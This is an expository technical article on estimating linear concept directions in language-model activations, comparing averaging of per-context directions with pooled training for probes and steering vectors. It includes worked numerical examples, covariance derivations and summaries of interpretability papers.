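# Finding a concept direction that holds across contexts: averaging separate directions or training on pooled data

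## Concept directions and why they fail in new contexts

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal state along which researchers can read or change some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, a request is harmful, or a subject is singular or plural. Researchers estimate these directions from labelled examples and use them to monitor a model, for instance by flagging false statements, or to alter its behaviour without retraining it. A direction that works on one kind of text often fails on another. Two simple remedies are to average directions estimated separately for each kind of text, or to estimate a single direction from all the text combined. Which remedy gives a direction that works on every kind of text depends on why the original direction failed and on what counts as working.

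### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of d numbers that can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, where d is often in the thousands. Each layer adds to this list instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture of a running sum under the name "residual stream". Most work on concept directions uses the residual stream at a single layer, often at the last token of the text.

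The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one fixed step led from female to male. For activations, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

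h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the activation and b is a constant. Each v is a unit vector representing a concept, and the v's are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each α is the amount of the corresponding concept in the text.

A single direction can't capture every concept. Some models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. They cite a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on the model's activations were 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. The information about the board was the same in both cases, and only the researchers'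 definition of the concept had changed. The choice of dataset, which determines the context, matters in a similar way.

### Reading and intervening

To read a concept from an activation, one computes a score:

s = w·h + c

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If w has length one, this is the projection of h onto w, or how far h extends in the direction of w. The number c sets the threshold, and a positive score counts as "concept present". A linear classifier of this kind is called a probe. Its accuracy depends on c, so many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

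There are two common ways to intervene. Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model runs, with a strength α that the researcher picks:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, where v has length one:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) illustrates this kind of erasure with grammatical number. In its two-dimensional picture, one axis represents whether a verb is singular or plural, and the other represents which verb it is. Setting the first coordinate to zero erases the number without changing which verb is represented.

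*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that steering depends on a vector's length, while ablation depends only on the line the vector lies on. Its example is the work of Arditi and colleagues on refusal. They added a vector to activations at full length, also projected out the same vector's line, and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are valid, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

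Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a concept is linearly decodable from the claim that the model's later computation uses it. A probe can support only the first claim. Testing the second requires changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes to match.

### Two estimators

The simplest way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. Take the average activation μ₁ of the examples that have the concept and subtract the average μ₀ of those that lack it:

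v = μ₁ − μ₀

The main alternative is logistic regression, which trains a probe. It models the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w·h + c), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

and searches for the w and c that give the correct labels the highest probability (in practice, by minimising the average of minus the logarithm of that probability). The trained w then serves as the direction.

Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions even with unlimited data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose, for example, that truth moves activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated, high-variance feature moves them along (1, 1). The difference in means is (1, 0), because the unrelated feature averages out. Logistic regression gives a direction close to (1, −1), because the unrelated feature does not affect scores along (1, −1). This makes (1,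 −1) the better classifier, but it is not the direction in which truth moves the activations.

Two directions that classify statements about equally well can have very different effects when added to a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark used difference in means and logistic regression to estimate truth directions from statements about cities, then added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

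To compare two directions u and v, most papers use cosine similarity, which is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Stretching some axes of the space changes the angle between the directions, and so changes their cosine similarity. Activations vary along relatively few axes, and if two probes differ only along an axis where nothing varies, the difference has no effect on their scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weighted the cosine by how much the test data vary along each axis. The weighted version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. A low cosine between two probes is thus only weak evidence that they would classify real text differently.

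### What counts as a context

A context is a setting in which we observe the concept. Karlekar and colleagues call this an "environment", and their examples include prompt style, source dataset, target group and language.

- **Negation.** The concept is truth. One context consists of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the other of the same statements with "not" inserted. Both contain true and false examples.
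- **Role-play.** The concept is harmfulness. In one context people put their requests plainly, and in the other they wrap them in role-play, hypotheticals or obscure wording. Harmless requests occur in both styles.
- **Language.** The concept is again harmfulness, and the contexts are English and German. A request and its translation have the same label but share almost no tokens.

In each case the label and the context are separate facts about an example. They need not be correlated, but they often are in the data researchers train on.

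### Why a direction fails to transfer

One reason a concept direction fails in a new context is that it picked up something that merely accompanies the concept in the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of plain statements about cities correlates at 0.85 with the probability the model gives to the text. For negated statements, the correlation is −0.63. The reversal makes sense because the model rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. A direction estimated only from plain statements could track how closely two words are associated instead of truth, and the training data would not reveal the difference. The direction would then label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

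The context itself can be the feature that accompanies the concept in the training data. Karlekar and colleagues used the difference in means to estimate a direction for singular against plural subjects in GPT-2. In their training data, 95% of singular subjects were in simple constructions and 95% of plural subjects were in constructions with a relative clause. The direction classified 93.3% of test examples correctly when the test data had the same mix, 50.0% when the mix was even, and 6.0% when it was reversed. A probe that recognised only the type of construction would score 95%, 50% and 5%, so the estimated direction was almost entirely a direction for relative clauses, not grammatical number.

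Such a feature can be hard to spot because it may lie in the model's own preferences rather than in the text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions for "correctness" largely follow how much probability the model gives to an answer. They built a steering vector meant to favour correct answers and applied it in Gemma-3-4B to questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

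A direction can also fail because the model may encode the concept differently in each context. The direction can then be accurate for its own context but useless elsewhere. This is harder to demonstrate, as shown by an experiment in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained a logistic regression on Gemma 3 27B's activations for true and false answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The direction now ranked false answers above true ones.

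Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary prompts is the true one. So they added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new direction that held up under both kinds of prompt. Then they replayed longer conversations in which the model played a role, such as a conscious being. The ranking flipped again on questions about the topic of the conversation ("Do you experience qualia?") but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. Training on both kinds of prompt made the direction work for those prompts but did not prevent it from failing in another context.

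This second flip could mean that the model encodes factuality differently once it has taken on a role, or that the new direction still follows something like "what this role calls for". A drop in a probe's score is consistent with both. A better test is whether any single direction works in all the contexts at once. If one does, the original estimate missed it, and better data or a better method can find it. If none does, the contexts differ, at least in what linear probes can detect. Karlekar and colleagues argue that forcing a single direction is then a mistake, because it discards the context-specific structure that carries the concept.

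### Three meanings of "invariant"

Papers on this problem look for a direction that is invariant, or general, or universal. They use these words for at least three properties, which can come apart:

- **Same direction.** Estimating the direction separately in each context gives roughly the same vector every time. The usual evidence is a high cosine similarity.
- **Same reading.** One direction classifies correctly in every context. The evidence is the probe's accuracy or AUROC in each.
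- **Same effect.** Steering along one direction, or ablating it, changes the model's behaviour in the intended way in every context.

A single direction can be used to measure a concept correctly in every context, even when the contexts have quite different concept directions. Suppose the concept moves activations along (1, 1) in one context and along (1, −1) in another. These directions are perpendicular, but the projection onto (1, 0) rises with the concept in both contexts. Ying and colleagues found a similar result for truthfulness. Probes from some domains failed badly on others, but a single probe trained on all the domains worked on all of them.

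A probe can also fail when the concept moves activations along the same vector in both contexts. If all the activations in one context start further along that vector, a single threshold may not work for both. The probe could then have a perfect AUROC within each context but still misclassify many examples in one of them, so it is worth checking whether a paper measures AUROC within contexts or accuracy at a common threshold.

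A direction can detect a concept correctly and still have no effect on behaviour. In the two-dimensional case above, later layers might respond only to the second coordinate, so adding (1, 0) would change nothing. When Ying and colleagues steered the model with their general truth direction, its answers got slightly worse, while most of the domain-specific directions helped. Different directions can also have much the same effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall.

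### Averaging and pooling

Averaging and pooling both need examples from several contexts. Averaging estimates a direction within each context and takes the mean, so it never compares examples from different contexts. Pooling estimates one direction from all the examples together. This compares examples across contexts, so any correlation between label and context can affect the estimate. In the two-dimensional case, the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), which gives the correct reading in both contexts. But two opposite directions would average to zero. Which procedure finds an invariant direction, when one exists, may depend on whether "invariant" refers to the direction, the reading or the effect.

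## What averaging and pooling compute

Averaging and pooling start from the same examples. With difference in means, pooling gives a weighted average of the directions from each context, plus a second term that depends on how far apart the contexts lie in activation space and how unevenly the labels are distributed across them. Probes trained as classifiers also depend on how much activations vary along each axis, which can make pooling the better choice.

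### The pooled difference in means

Within a context c, the positive examples have a mean activation and so do the negative ones. Write m_c for the midpoint between these two means and d_c for their difference, positive minus negative. The positive mean is then m_c + d_c/2 and the negative mean is m_c − d_c/2. The vector d_c is the context direction, and averaging over K contexts gives

average = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_K)/K

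Pooling ignores which context an example came from. Let p_c be the share of all positive examples that come from context c, and q_c the share of all negative examples. The mean of all the positives is the sum over contexts of p_c·(m_c + d_c/2), and the mean of all the negatives is the sum of q_c·(m_c − d_c/2). Subtracting the second from the first gives

pooled difference = Σ ((p_c + q_c)/2)·d_c + Σ (p_c − q_c)·m_c

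The first sum is a weighted average of the context directions. The second contains only midpoints, so it doesn't measure what the concept does inside any context. The shares p_c add up to one, and so do the q_c, so moving every context by the same amount leaves the second sum unchanged, and only the distances between contexts affect it. With two contexts, A and B, the second sum is (p_B − q_B)·(m_B − m_A), which is the gap between the contexts multiplied by the strength of the label-context correlation.

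Demographers have used this identity since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa applied it to find how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age structure. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives her formula, which has two parts. One multiplies the average death rate in each age group by the difference in the group's population share. The other multiplies the average share by the difference in death rates. For concept directions, the positives and negatives replace the two populations, and the contexts replace the age groups. The split between the two parts depends on the choice of reference. Using the negative means instead of the midpoints, and weighting each d_c by p_c alone, would give the same total. Midpoints have the advantage of treating the two classes alike.

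If every context has the same proportion of positives, even if it isn't one half, then p_c = q_c and the second sum is zero. Pooling then weights each context's direction by that context's share of the data, so it gives the same vector as averaging when the contexts are of equal size.

When the contexts have unequal amounts of data, averaging and pooling again give different directions. Suppose the context directions are (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0), and 90% of the data come from the first context. Averaging gives (2, 0, 0), but pooling gives (2, 1.6, 0), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the average. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) lists a similar problem among its limitations. The researchers built their vectors from GoEmotions, whose emotion categories differ in size, without reweighting them. The vectors may therefore partly reflect how common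 each category is.

For the second sum to vanish, the proportions of positives and negatives have to match inside each context, not just overall. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, uses 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples of each concept. This prevents a bias from unequal class sizes, but if the positives came mainly from one kind of text and the negatives from another, the pooled difference would still include the difference between the texts.

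The second sum can also hide a real effect. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) gives an example with correlations instead of directions, from a study of language models on African-language text. One statistic of the model's activations had a correlation of 0.296 with an outcome measure when the researchers pooled all the languages, but only 0.061 when they controlled for language. Another had a pooled correlation of −0.009, but −0.127 under the same control. Someone choosing between the two by pooled correlation would have kept the first, even though the second had the stronger correlation after controlling for language.

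### Example 1: averaging recovers the shared axis

Consider two contexts in a three-dimensional space:

- m_A = (0, 0, −2) and m_B = (0, 0, 2)
- d_A = (2, 2, 0) and d_B = (2, −2, 0)

The concept increases activations along the first axis in both contexts, A and B. Along the second axis, it increases them in A and decreases them in B. The third axis separates the contexts and is unrelated to the concept. The data has equal numbers of positives and negatives, with 95% of the positives in B and 95% of the negatives in A.

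Averaging gives (2, 0, 0), which lies on the shared axis. The pooled difference weights each context direction by one half, so its first sum is also (2, 0, 0). Its second sum is 0.9·(m_B − m_A) = (0, 0, 3.6). Pooling therefore gives (2, 0, 3.6), whose cosine with the shared axis is 0.49.

The class means project onto this direction at −5.2 in A and 9.2 in B for the positives, and at −9.2 in A and 5.2 in B for the negatives. The natural threshold is zero, halfway between the two pooled means, so everything in B is classified as positive and everything in A as negative. Ignoring noise, the direction classifies 95% of the training examples correctly, 50% of a test set with no correlation, and 5% of a test set in which the correlation reverses. The direction for grammatical number that Karlekar and colleagues estimated in GPT-2 behaved in almost the same way.

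The positives still score 4 points above the negatives within each context, so the AUROC would be perfect if computed separately for A and B, but about 0.10 over the whole reversed test set. When used for steering, the pooled vector moves an activation 3.6 units towards context B for every 2 units along the shared axis, so it would mainly make text from A look like text from B.

Weaker correlations do less damage, as the same calculation shows:

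| Share of positives in B, and of negatives in A | Pooled direction | Cosine with shared axis | Accuracy when the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% | (2, 0, 0.8) | 0.93 | 100% |
| 75% | (2, 0, 2) | 0.71 | 25% |
| 95% | (2, 0, 3.6) | 0.49 | 5% |

Accuracy collapses at a share of 62.5%, where the gap between the contexts begins to outweigh the concept in the score. The drop would be gradual with noisy activations. The share at which accuracy collapses depends on how far apart the contexts are, so no level of correlation is safe in general.

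### Trained probes and the pooled covariance

Logistic regression has no simple formula for its direction, but linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another way to train a linear classifier, does:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

S is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how examples scatter around their own class mean, averaged over the two classes. If the axes are uncorrelated, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each coordinate of the mean difference by the variance along that axis, so an axis with four times the variance gets a quarter of the weight. In general, multiplying the mean difference by S⁻¹ gives the direction with the largest gap between the class means relative to the spread within classes.

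LDA is a reasonable stand-in for logistic regression on language-model activations. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) used each as a reference for comparing probes and got nearly the same similarities in every setting they tried. The difference in means matched both less closely. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the plain difference in means to trace how a concept arises in the model, and uses the covariance-corrected version only to measure classification accuracy.

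When we train a separate discriminant in each context, each covariance describes the noise within that context. If all contexts have the same noise covariance W, the average of the discriminants is W⁻¹ times the average of the d_c, so multiplying by W⁻¹ before or after averaging gives the same result.

Pooling changes the covariance itself. Each class now has one mean for all contexts together, and examples scatter around it for two reasons. They vary within their own context, and the class means of the contexts differ from one another. For equal-sized contexts with balanced labels, the total comes to

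S_pooled = W + Cov(m_c) + ¼·Cov(d_c)

where Cov(m_c) is the covariance of the midpoints across contexts and Cov(d_c) is the covariance of the context directions. The formula follows from the class means. Relative to the pooled positive mean, the positive mean of context c is off by the deviation of its midpoint plus half the deviation of its direction. For the negatives it is the midpoint's deviation minus half the direction's. When one squares these and averages over the two classes, the cross terms cancel.

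The last term can make pooling better than averaging. On an axis where the concept's effect varies between contexts, Cov(d_c) is large, so S_pooled⁻¹ gives that axis less weight. A classifier trained on pooled data can therefore favour axes where the effect is consistent, even without context labels.

Research on domain generalisation, which aims to train classifiers that work on new kinds of data, deliberately uses this scatter. *Scatter Component Analysis* (2015) defines the within-class scatter on the mixture of all labelled domains and relates it to the classical discriminant. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019) transforms the data to minimise a similar quantity, so that examples of a class from different domains move closer to a common mean.

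### Example 2: pooling comes closer to the shared axis

Take three contexts of equal size in two dimensions. Labels are balanced in each, all midpoints are at zero, and the noise has a variance of 0.1 along both axes. The context directions are

d_A = (1, 3), d_B = (1, 0), d_C = (1, 0)

The concept has the same effect along the first axis in all three contexts. Along the second, it has a large effect in A and none in B or C.

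The average of the three directions is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared axis. The average of the three discriminants is (10, 10), which points the same way. The pooled difference in means is also (1, 1), because the labels are balanced and the sizes are equal, so pooling has no benefit over averaging for difference in means here.

The pooled discriminant does better. The context directions do not vary along the first axis, so the pooled variance there is just the noise, 0.1. Along the second axis, their values are 3, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 2. A quarter of that is 0.5, and adding the noise gives a pooled variance of 0.6. Dividing the mean difference (1, 1) by these variances gives (10, 1.67), whose cosine with the shared axis is 0.99.

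To see how much the difference matters in a new context D, suppose the effect on the second axis is reversed there, so that d_D = (1, −3), again with a midpoint of zero. The table gives each direction's accuracy with a threshold at zero and normally distributed noise. The directions are rescaled so that their first coordinate is 1.

| Procedure | Direction | Cosine with shared axis | Accuracy in B and C | Accuracy in D |
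|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of differences or of discriminants | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 87% | 1% |
| Average after scaling to length one | (1, 0.41) | 0.93 | 93% | 37% |
| Pooled discriminant | (1, 0.17) | 0.99 | 94% | 78% |
| Shared axis | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 94% | 94% |

The scaled average and the pooled discriminant are almost equally accurate in B and C, but their accuracies differ widely in D. Even with a cosine of 0.99, accuracy drops considerably in a context that differs sharply from the training contexts.

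The pooled discriminant's advantage shrinks as the noise grows relative to the disagreement. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.1, the pooled variances would be 1 and 1.5, and the cosine would drop to 0.83. With still more noise, the pooled discriminant approaches the plain average.

Regularisation has a similar effect. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, use a version of LDA that replaces the covariance with a blend:

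S(γ) = (1 − γ)·S + γ·(average variance)·I

where I is the identity matrix. At γ = 0 this is ordinary LDA, and at γ = 1 it is the difference in means. In Example 2, setting γ to 0.5 lowers the cosine of the pooled discriminant from 0.99 to 0.90, and setting it to 1 lowers it to 0.71. Alpman and Altun also note that logistic regression with an ordinary squared penalty on its weights approaches the difference in means as the penalty grows, if the data are balanced and centred. A heavily regularised probe therefore loses what it gained from pooling. There is still good reason to regularise, since estimates of a large covariance matrix are noisy.

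The benefit also requires several contexts in the training data. *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a test of about 1,500 truth probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, with eight methods and 18 datasets. LDA did better than difference in means on the dataset it was trained on and worse on others. This result is consistent with Example 2 because each probe was trained on only one dataset. The covariance of a single dataset contains no scatter between it and the others, so LDA could not identify the axes on which the datasets differ.

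### When the pooled covariance helps and when it hurts

The same mechanism can partly improve pooling in Example 1. Within each class, 5% of the examples lie in the minority context, 4 units away from the rest along the third axis. This adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 16 = 0.76 to the variance along that axis. With a noise variance of 0.1, the pooled discriminant is (20, 0, 4.2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared axis and puts all four class means on the correct side of the threshold. With a noise variance of 1, it is (2, 0, 2.05) and classifies by context again. The switch to classifying by context happens at a noise variance of about 0.29.

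A few counterexamples can correct a trained probe if the noise is low, but real activations may be less favourable. In the grammatical-number experiment by Karlekar and colleagues, logistic regression on pooled data also scored well below chance when the correlation reversed.

In other cases the covariance makes pooling worse. The term Cov(m_c) reduces the weight on any axis along which the context midpoints differ, and this can include the shared axis. Suppose the midpoints in Example 2 were (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) instead of zero. Their variance along the first axis is 0.67, so the pooled variances become 0.77 and 0.6. The pooled discriminant becomes (1.30, 1.67), with a cosine of 0.62, which is worse than the plain average.

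This result makes some sense if one threshold must serve all contexts, because an axis is less useful when the contexts have different baselines along it. But the baseline doesn't matter for ranking examples within a context or for steering, so moving the discriminant away from the shared axis has no benefit for these uses.

Differences in strength also count as disagreement, even when the sign is the same in every context. If the concept moved activations along the first axis by 4 in one context and by 1 in two others, the variance of those values would again be 2. Pooling would then add 0.5 to the variance of that axis, as it does to the second axis in Example 2.

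### Scaling and weighting the context directions

Averaging raw context directions gives the longer ones more influence. In Example 2, d_A has length 3.16 and the other two have length 1. Scaling each direction to length 1 before averaging raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.93.

Scaling can also make the average worse. Suppose d_A is instead (0.1, 0.3), which points the same way but is ten times shorter. The raw average is then (0.7, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.99. Scaling stretches the short vector to length one and lowers the cosine to 0.93. Whether scaling helps depends on whether the unusual contexts have long or short directions.

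Braun measured the lengths of the differences between paired activations in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 500 samples from each dataset. The differences tended to be shorter in datasets on which steering was unreliable. Dividing by each dataset's mean length removed most of the variation between datasets. Averaging raw vectors tends to give less weight to datasets with short differences, which are often the ones for which a steering vector works poorly. Scaling the vectors removes this benefit, but it also prevents one dataset with unusually large activations from dominating the average.

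The length of a trained probe's weight vector depends on more than the size of the concept's effect. A discriminant W_c⁻¹d_c becomes ten times longer if the noise in its context is ten times smaller, even when the concept has the same effect. The length of a logistic regression's weight vector depends on how well the classes separate and how strong the regularisation is. Averaging raw probe weights therefore favours contexts where classification is easy, so there is a stronger case for scaling probes than for scaling mean differences.

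Alpman and Altun scaled their directions to length one before averaging. They were transferring probes between language models, so each direction came from a different model. They first rotated each one into the target model's activation space. Averaging over several source models closed 38–46% of the remaining performance gap on tasks with room to improve. They also tried averaging within each model family first, so that families with many members would not dominate, but this changed AUROC by no more than 0.002.

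A more careful approach is to choose the weights from the data. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal*, write each context direction as a shared vector plus a random deviation:

d_c = d_shared + δ_c

They then form a weighted sum of the discriminants and work out which weights give the lowest error in one target context. When all the contexts have the same covariance, the weight of each other context is inversely proportional to

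α_c²/σ² + τ_c

Here α_c² is the expected squared length of the deviation, σ² is the noise variance, and τ_c is larger when the context has few examples relative to the number of dimensions. In simulations with three contexts and 100 dimensions, the estimated weights gave a lower error than either equal weights or a pooled discriminant.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of a deviation by comparing a direction's squared length with its average dot product with the others. In Example 2, this gives 10 − 1 = 9 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B and C. With C as the target, nearly all the weight would go to B and C, and the weighted average would lie close to the shared axis. Weighted averaging can therefore do what the pooled covariance does, as long as most contexts agree. But the method aims at accuracy in the target context and treats the target's own deviation as useful signal, whereas an invariant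 direction should exclude that deviation.

### Centring, balancing and matched pairs

If we know each example's context, we can remove the second sum from the pooled difference. The simplest way is to subtract each context's mean activation from its examples before pooling. The midpoints then no longer depend on where the contexts lie, so a gap between contexts cannot contribute to the direction.

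When labels are unbalanced, however, the mean of a context is not its midpoint, because it lies closer to the more common class. With equal numbers of positives and negatives overall, centring on the mean and then pooling gives

Σ (2·p_c·q_c/(p_c + q_c))·d_c

This is a weighted sum of context directions, with no midpoints. In Example 1, each weight is 0.095 and the result is (0.38, 0, 0). The direction is correct, but the vector is about a fifth as long as the average, which matters if you add it to activations without rescaling it. Subtracting the midpoint instead of the mean avoids the shrinkage and gives (2, 0, 0).

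Computing a midpoint requires labels, though, and a new context may have none. One can estimate the mean from unlabelled text, but it depends on the proportion of positives in that text. If 95% of the examples are positive, the overall mean is very close to the mean of the positive examples. After centring, the positives are barely above a threshold of zero, and a little noise will push many of them below it.

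Another way is to balance the labels in each context by discarding or reweighting examples. Suppose Example 1 has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. Context A then has 50 positives and 950 negatives, and B has the reverse. Cutting every group to 50 leaves 200 of the 2,000 examples. Reweighting keeps them all but counts each example from the small groups 19 times as heavily as one from the large groups, so the result depends strongly on the 100 examples in the small groups.

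If all four groups get the same total weight, the pooled difference in means equals the average of the context directions. For this estimator, averaging is therefore a special case of pooling, with weights chosen to remove the correlation and the effect of size. For a trained probe, reweighted pooling differs from averaging because the scatter between contexts remains in the covariance. In Example 1, the reweighted pooled discriminant lies exactly on the shared axis whatever the noise. In Example 2, where the data are already balanced, its cosine stays at 0.99. Also centring each context brings the cosine back to 0.99 in the version of Example 2 with spread-out midpoints.

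Centring can remove too much. Zhang and colleagues compute their shared covariance after subtracting the mean of each class within each context. This removes the scatter of the directions as well as that of the midpoints, so S becomes W again. That suits a method that handles disagreement through weights. With equal weights, the method would give 0.71 in Example 2, the same as plain averaging.

With matched pairs, each positive example has a negative counterpart from the same context, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. Every context then has as many positives as negatives, so the midpoints cancel. *How well do truth probes generalise?* notes in a footnote that the difference of the means equals the mean of the differences for such pairs, so subtracting each question's mean doesn't change that estimator's result. In the paper's tests, this subtraction made little difference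 to logistic regression but clearly helped principal component analysis, which finds the axis of greatest variation without using labels and can easily pick up variation between questions.

The same idea works when the context is the prompt's correct answer. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that represents which of two instructions a model received. It computes the difference between the instructions separately for prompts whose correct answer is "true" and prompts whose correct answer is "false", then averages the two differences with equal weight. It then removes the component along a direction for the answer itself. The paper notes that other forms of answer information can remain, since this step removes only one linear direction.

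Pairing examples does not remove a feature that differs in the same way within every pair. If the positive member always ends in one answer code and the negative member in another, the difference between the codes becomes part of the direction. Varying the assignment of codes addresses this. For this purpose, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares directions from one standard assignment with "mapping-balanced" directions.

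### Contexts with only one label

All these remedies need examples of both labels in each context. If A contains only negatives, it has no positive mean, so there is no d_A to average. Reweighting cannot supply the missing group. Centring each context on its mean gives A a weight of zero, because p_A is zero in the formula above.

Pooling still returns a vector when concept and context are perfectly correlated, so the problem is easy to overlook. In Example 1, if all the positives are in B and all the negatives in A, pooling gives (2, 0, 4), and the training accuracy would be perfect. The data would look the same if the contexts had the same midpoint and the concept moved activations along (2, 0, 4) in both, so no method can tell these two cases apart from the labelled examples alone.

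The pooled covariance doesn't help either when the correlation is complete. In Example 1, it corrected the probe because 5% of each class lay in the other context. Without those points, no class has any scatter between contexts, so the variance along the third axis is only the noise and the correction disappears.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case very close to this. The models had to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On items whose correct answer was "contradiction", the models almost always output "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. A vector built from the difference between successes and failures therefore has to be close to the difference between the two output labels, whether or not it contains anything about reasoning. A vector estimated with principal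 component analysis instead had the same fault, and steering with it lowered accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%. The researchers propose testing such a vector on items that follow a different rule, where simply preferring one label would cause errors.

Speaker recognition has long faced a milder version of the problem. The classes are speakers, the contexts are sources of speech, and the recordings often do not include every speaker in every source. The variation within one speaker's recordings then understates the effect of the source. McLaren, Mandasari and van Leeuwen (2012), in *Source normalization for language-independent speaker recognition using i-vectors*, report that their normalisation method estimates this unwanted variation more accurately than earlier methods when the data do not show it for each speaker.

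If a context has examples of only one of a concept's two labels, even a few examples of the other would give it a direction, though a noisy one. Without them, one can leave the context out or assume that the concept has the same direction there as elsewhere, but examples of one label aren't enough to test that assumption.

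## How a concept's directions differ from context to context

If every context has examples of both labels, we can find a concept direction in each context and compare these directions. The angles between them determine how much they have in common, and therefore what averaging or pooling can recover.

### Four arrangements

Two context directions can be parallel, partly overlapping, orthogonal (at right angles) or opposed. The table shows what happens in each case when contexts A and B are the same size, have balanced labels, and have directions of the same length. The noise is equal along every axis, with a standard deviation one quarter of that length. Scores are centred on each context's midpoint.

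| Arrangement | Cosine between A and B | Length of the average, relative to each | Accuracy of A's direction in B | Accuracy of the average in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| Partly overlapping | 0.5 | 0.87 | 84% | 96% |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 92% |
| Nearly opposed | −0.9 | 0.22 | 4% | 67% |
| Opposed | −1 | 0 | 2% | no direction |

The accuracy of A's direction in B follows from a formula that Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive for the error of a transferred probe:

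error ≈ Φ(−(|d_B|/2σ_B)·cos(d_A, d_B))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ_B is the standard deviation of B's scores along A's direction. The error depends on both the cosine and the size of the concept's effect relative to the noise, so a cosine of 0.5 can mean good transfer for one concept and poor transfer for another.

When a concept's directions in contexts A and B are orthogonal, A's direction is useless in B, but the average of the two works well in both contexts. The average does better than chance even when the two directions are nearly opposite. A shared direction is impossible only when they are exactly opposite, because any direction whose score rises with the concept in A then has a score that falls with it in B.

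Pooling gives the same direction as averaging in every row. This is true by construction for the difference in means. It also holds for the pooled discriminant, because when d_A and d_B have equal lengths, their difference is perpendicular to their sum. The extra variance from the disagreement between d_A and d_B lies along their difference, so it doesn't change the weight on the sum.

A correlation between label and context is most harmful when the concept's directions in the two contexts are opposite. The concept's effects then cancel, and the pooled difference in means contains only the gap between the contexts.

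### A shared direction plus context-specific parts

In a simple model of partial overlap, each context's direction is d_shared + δ_c, the same split Zhang and colleagues use. The model also assumes that d_shared and every δ_c have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Perpendicularity is a reasonable default because independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

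The dot product of two context directions is then 1, from the shared part alone, and each has length √2. Their cosine is 1/2. The cosine between one context direction and the shared direction is 1/√2, or 0.71. Averaging K of them keeps d_shared at full length and shrinks the context-specific remainder to length 1/√K, so the cosine between the average and the shared direction is

1/√(1 + 1/K)

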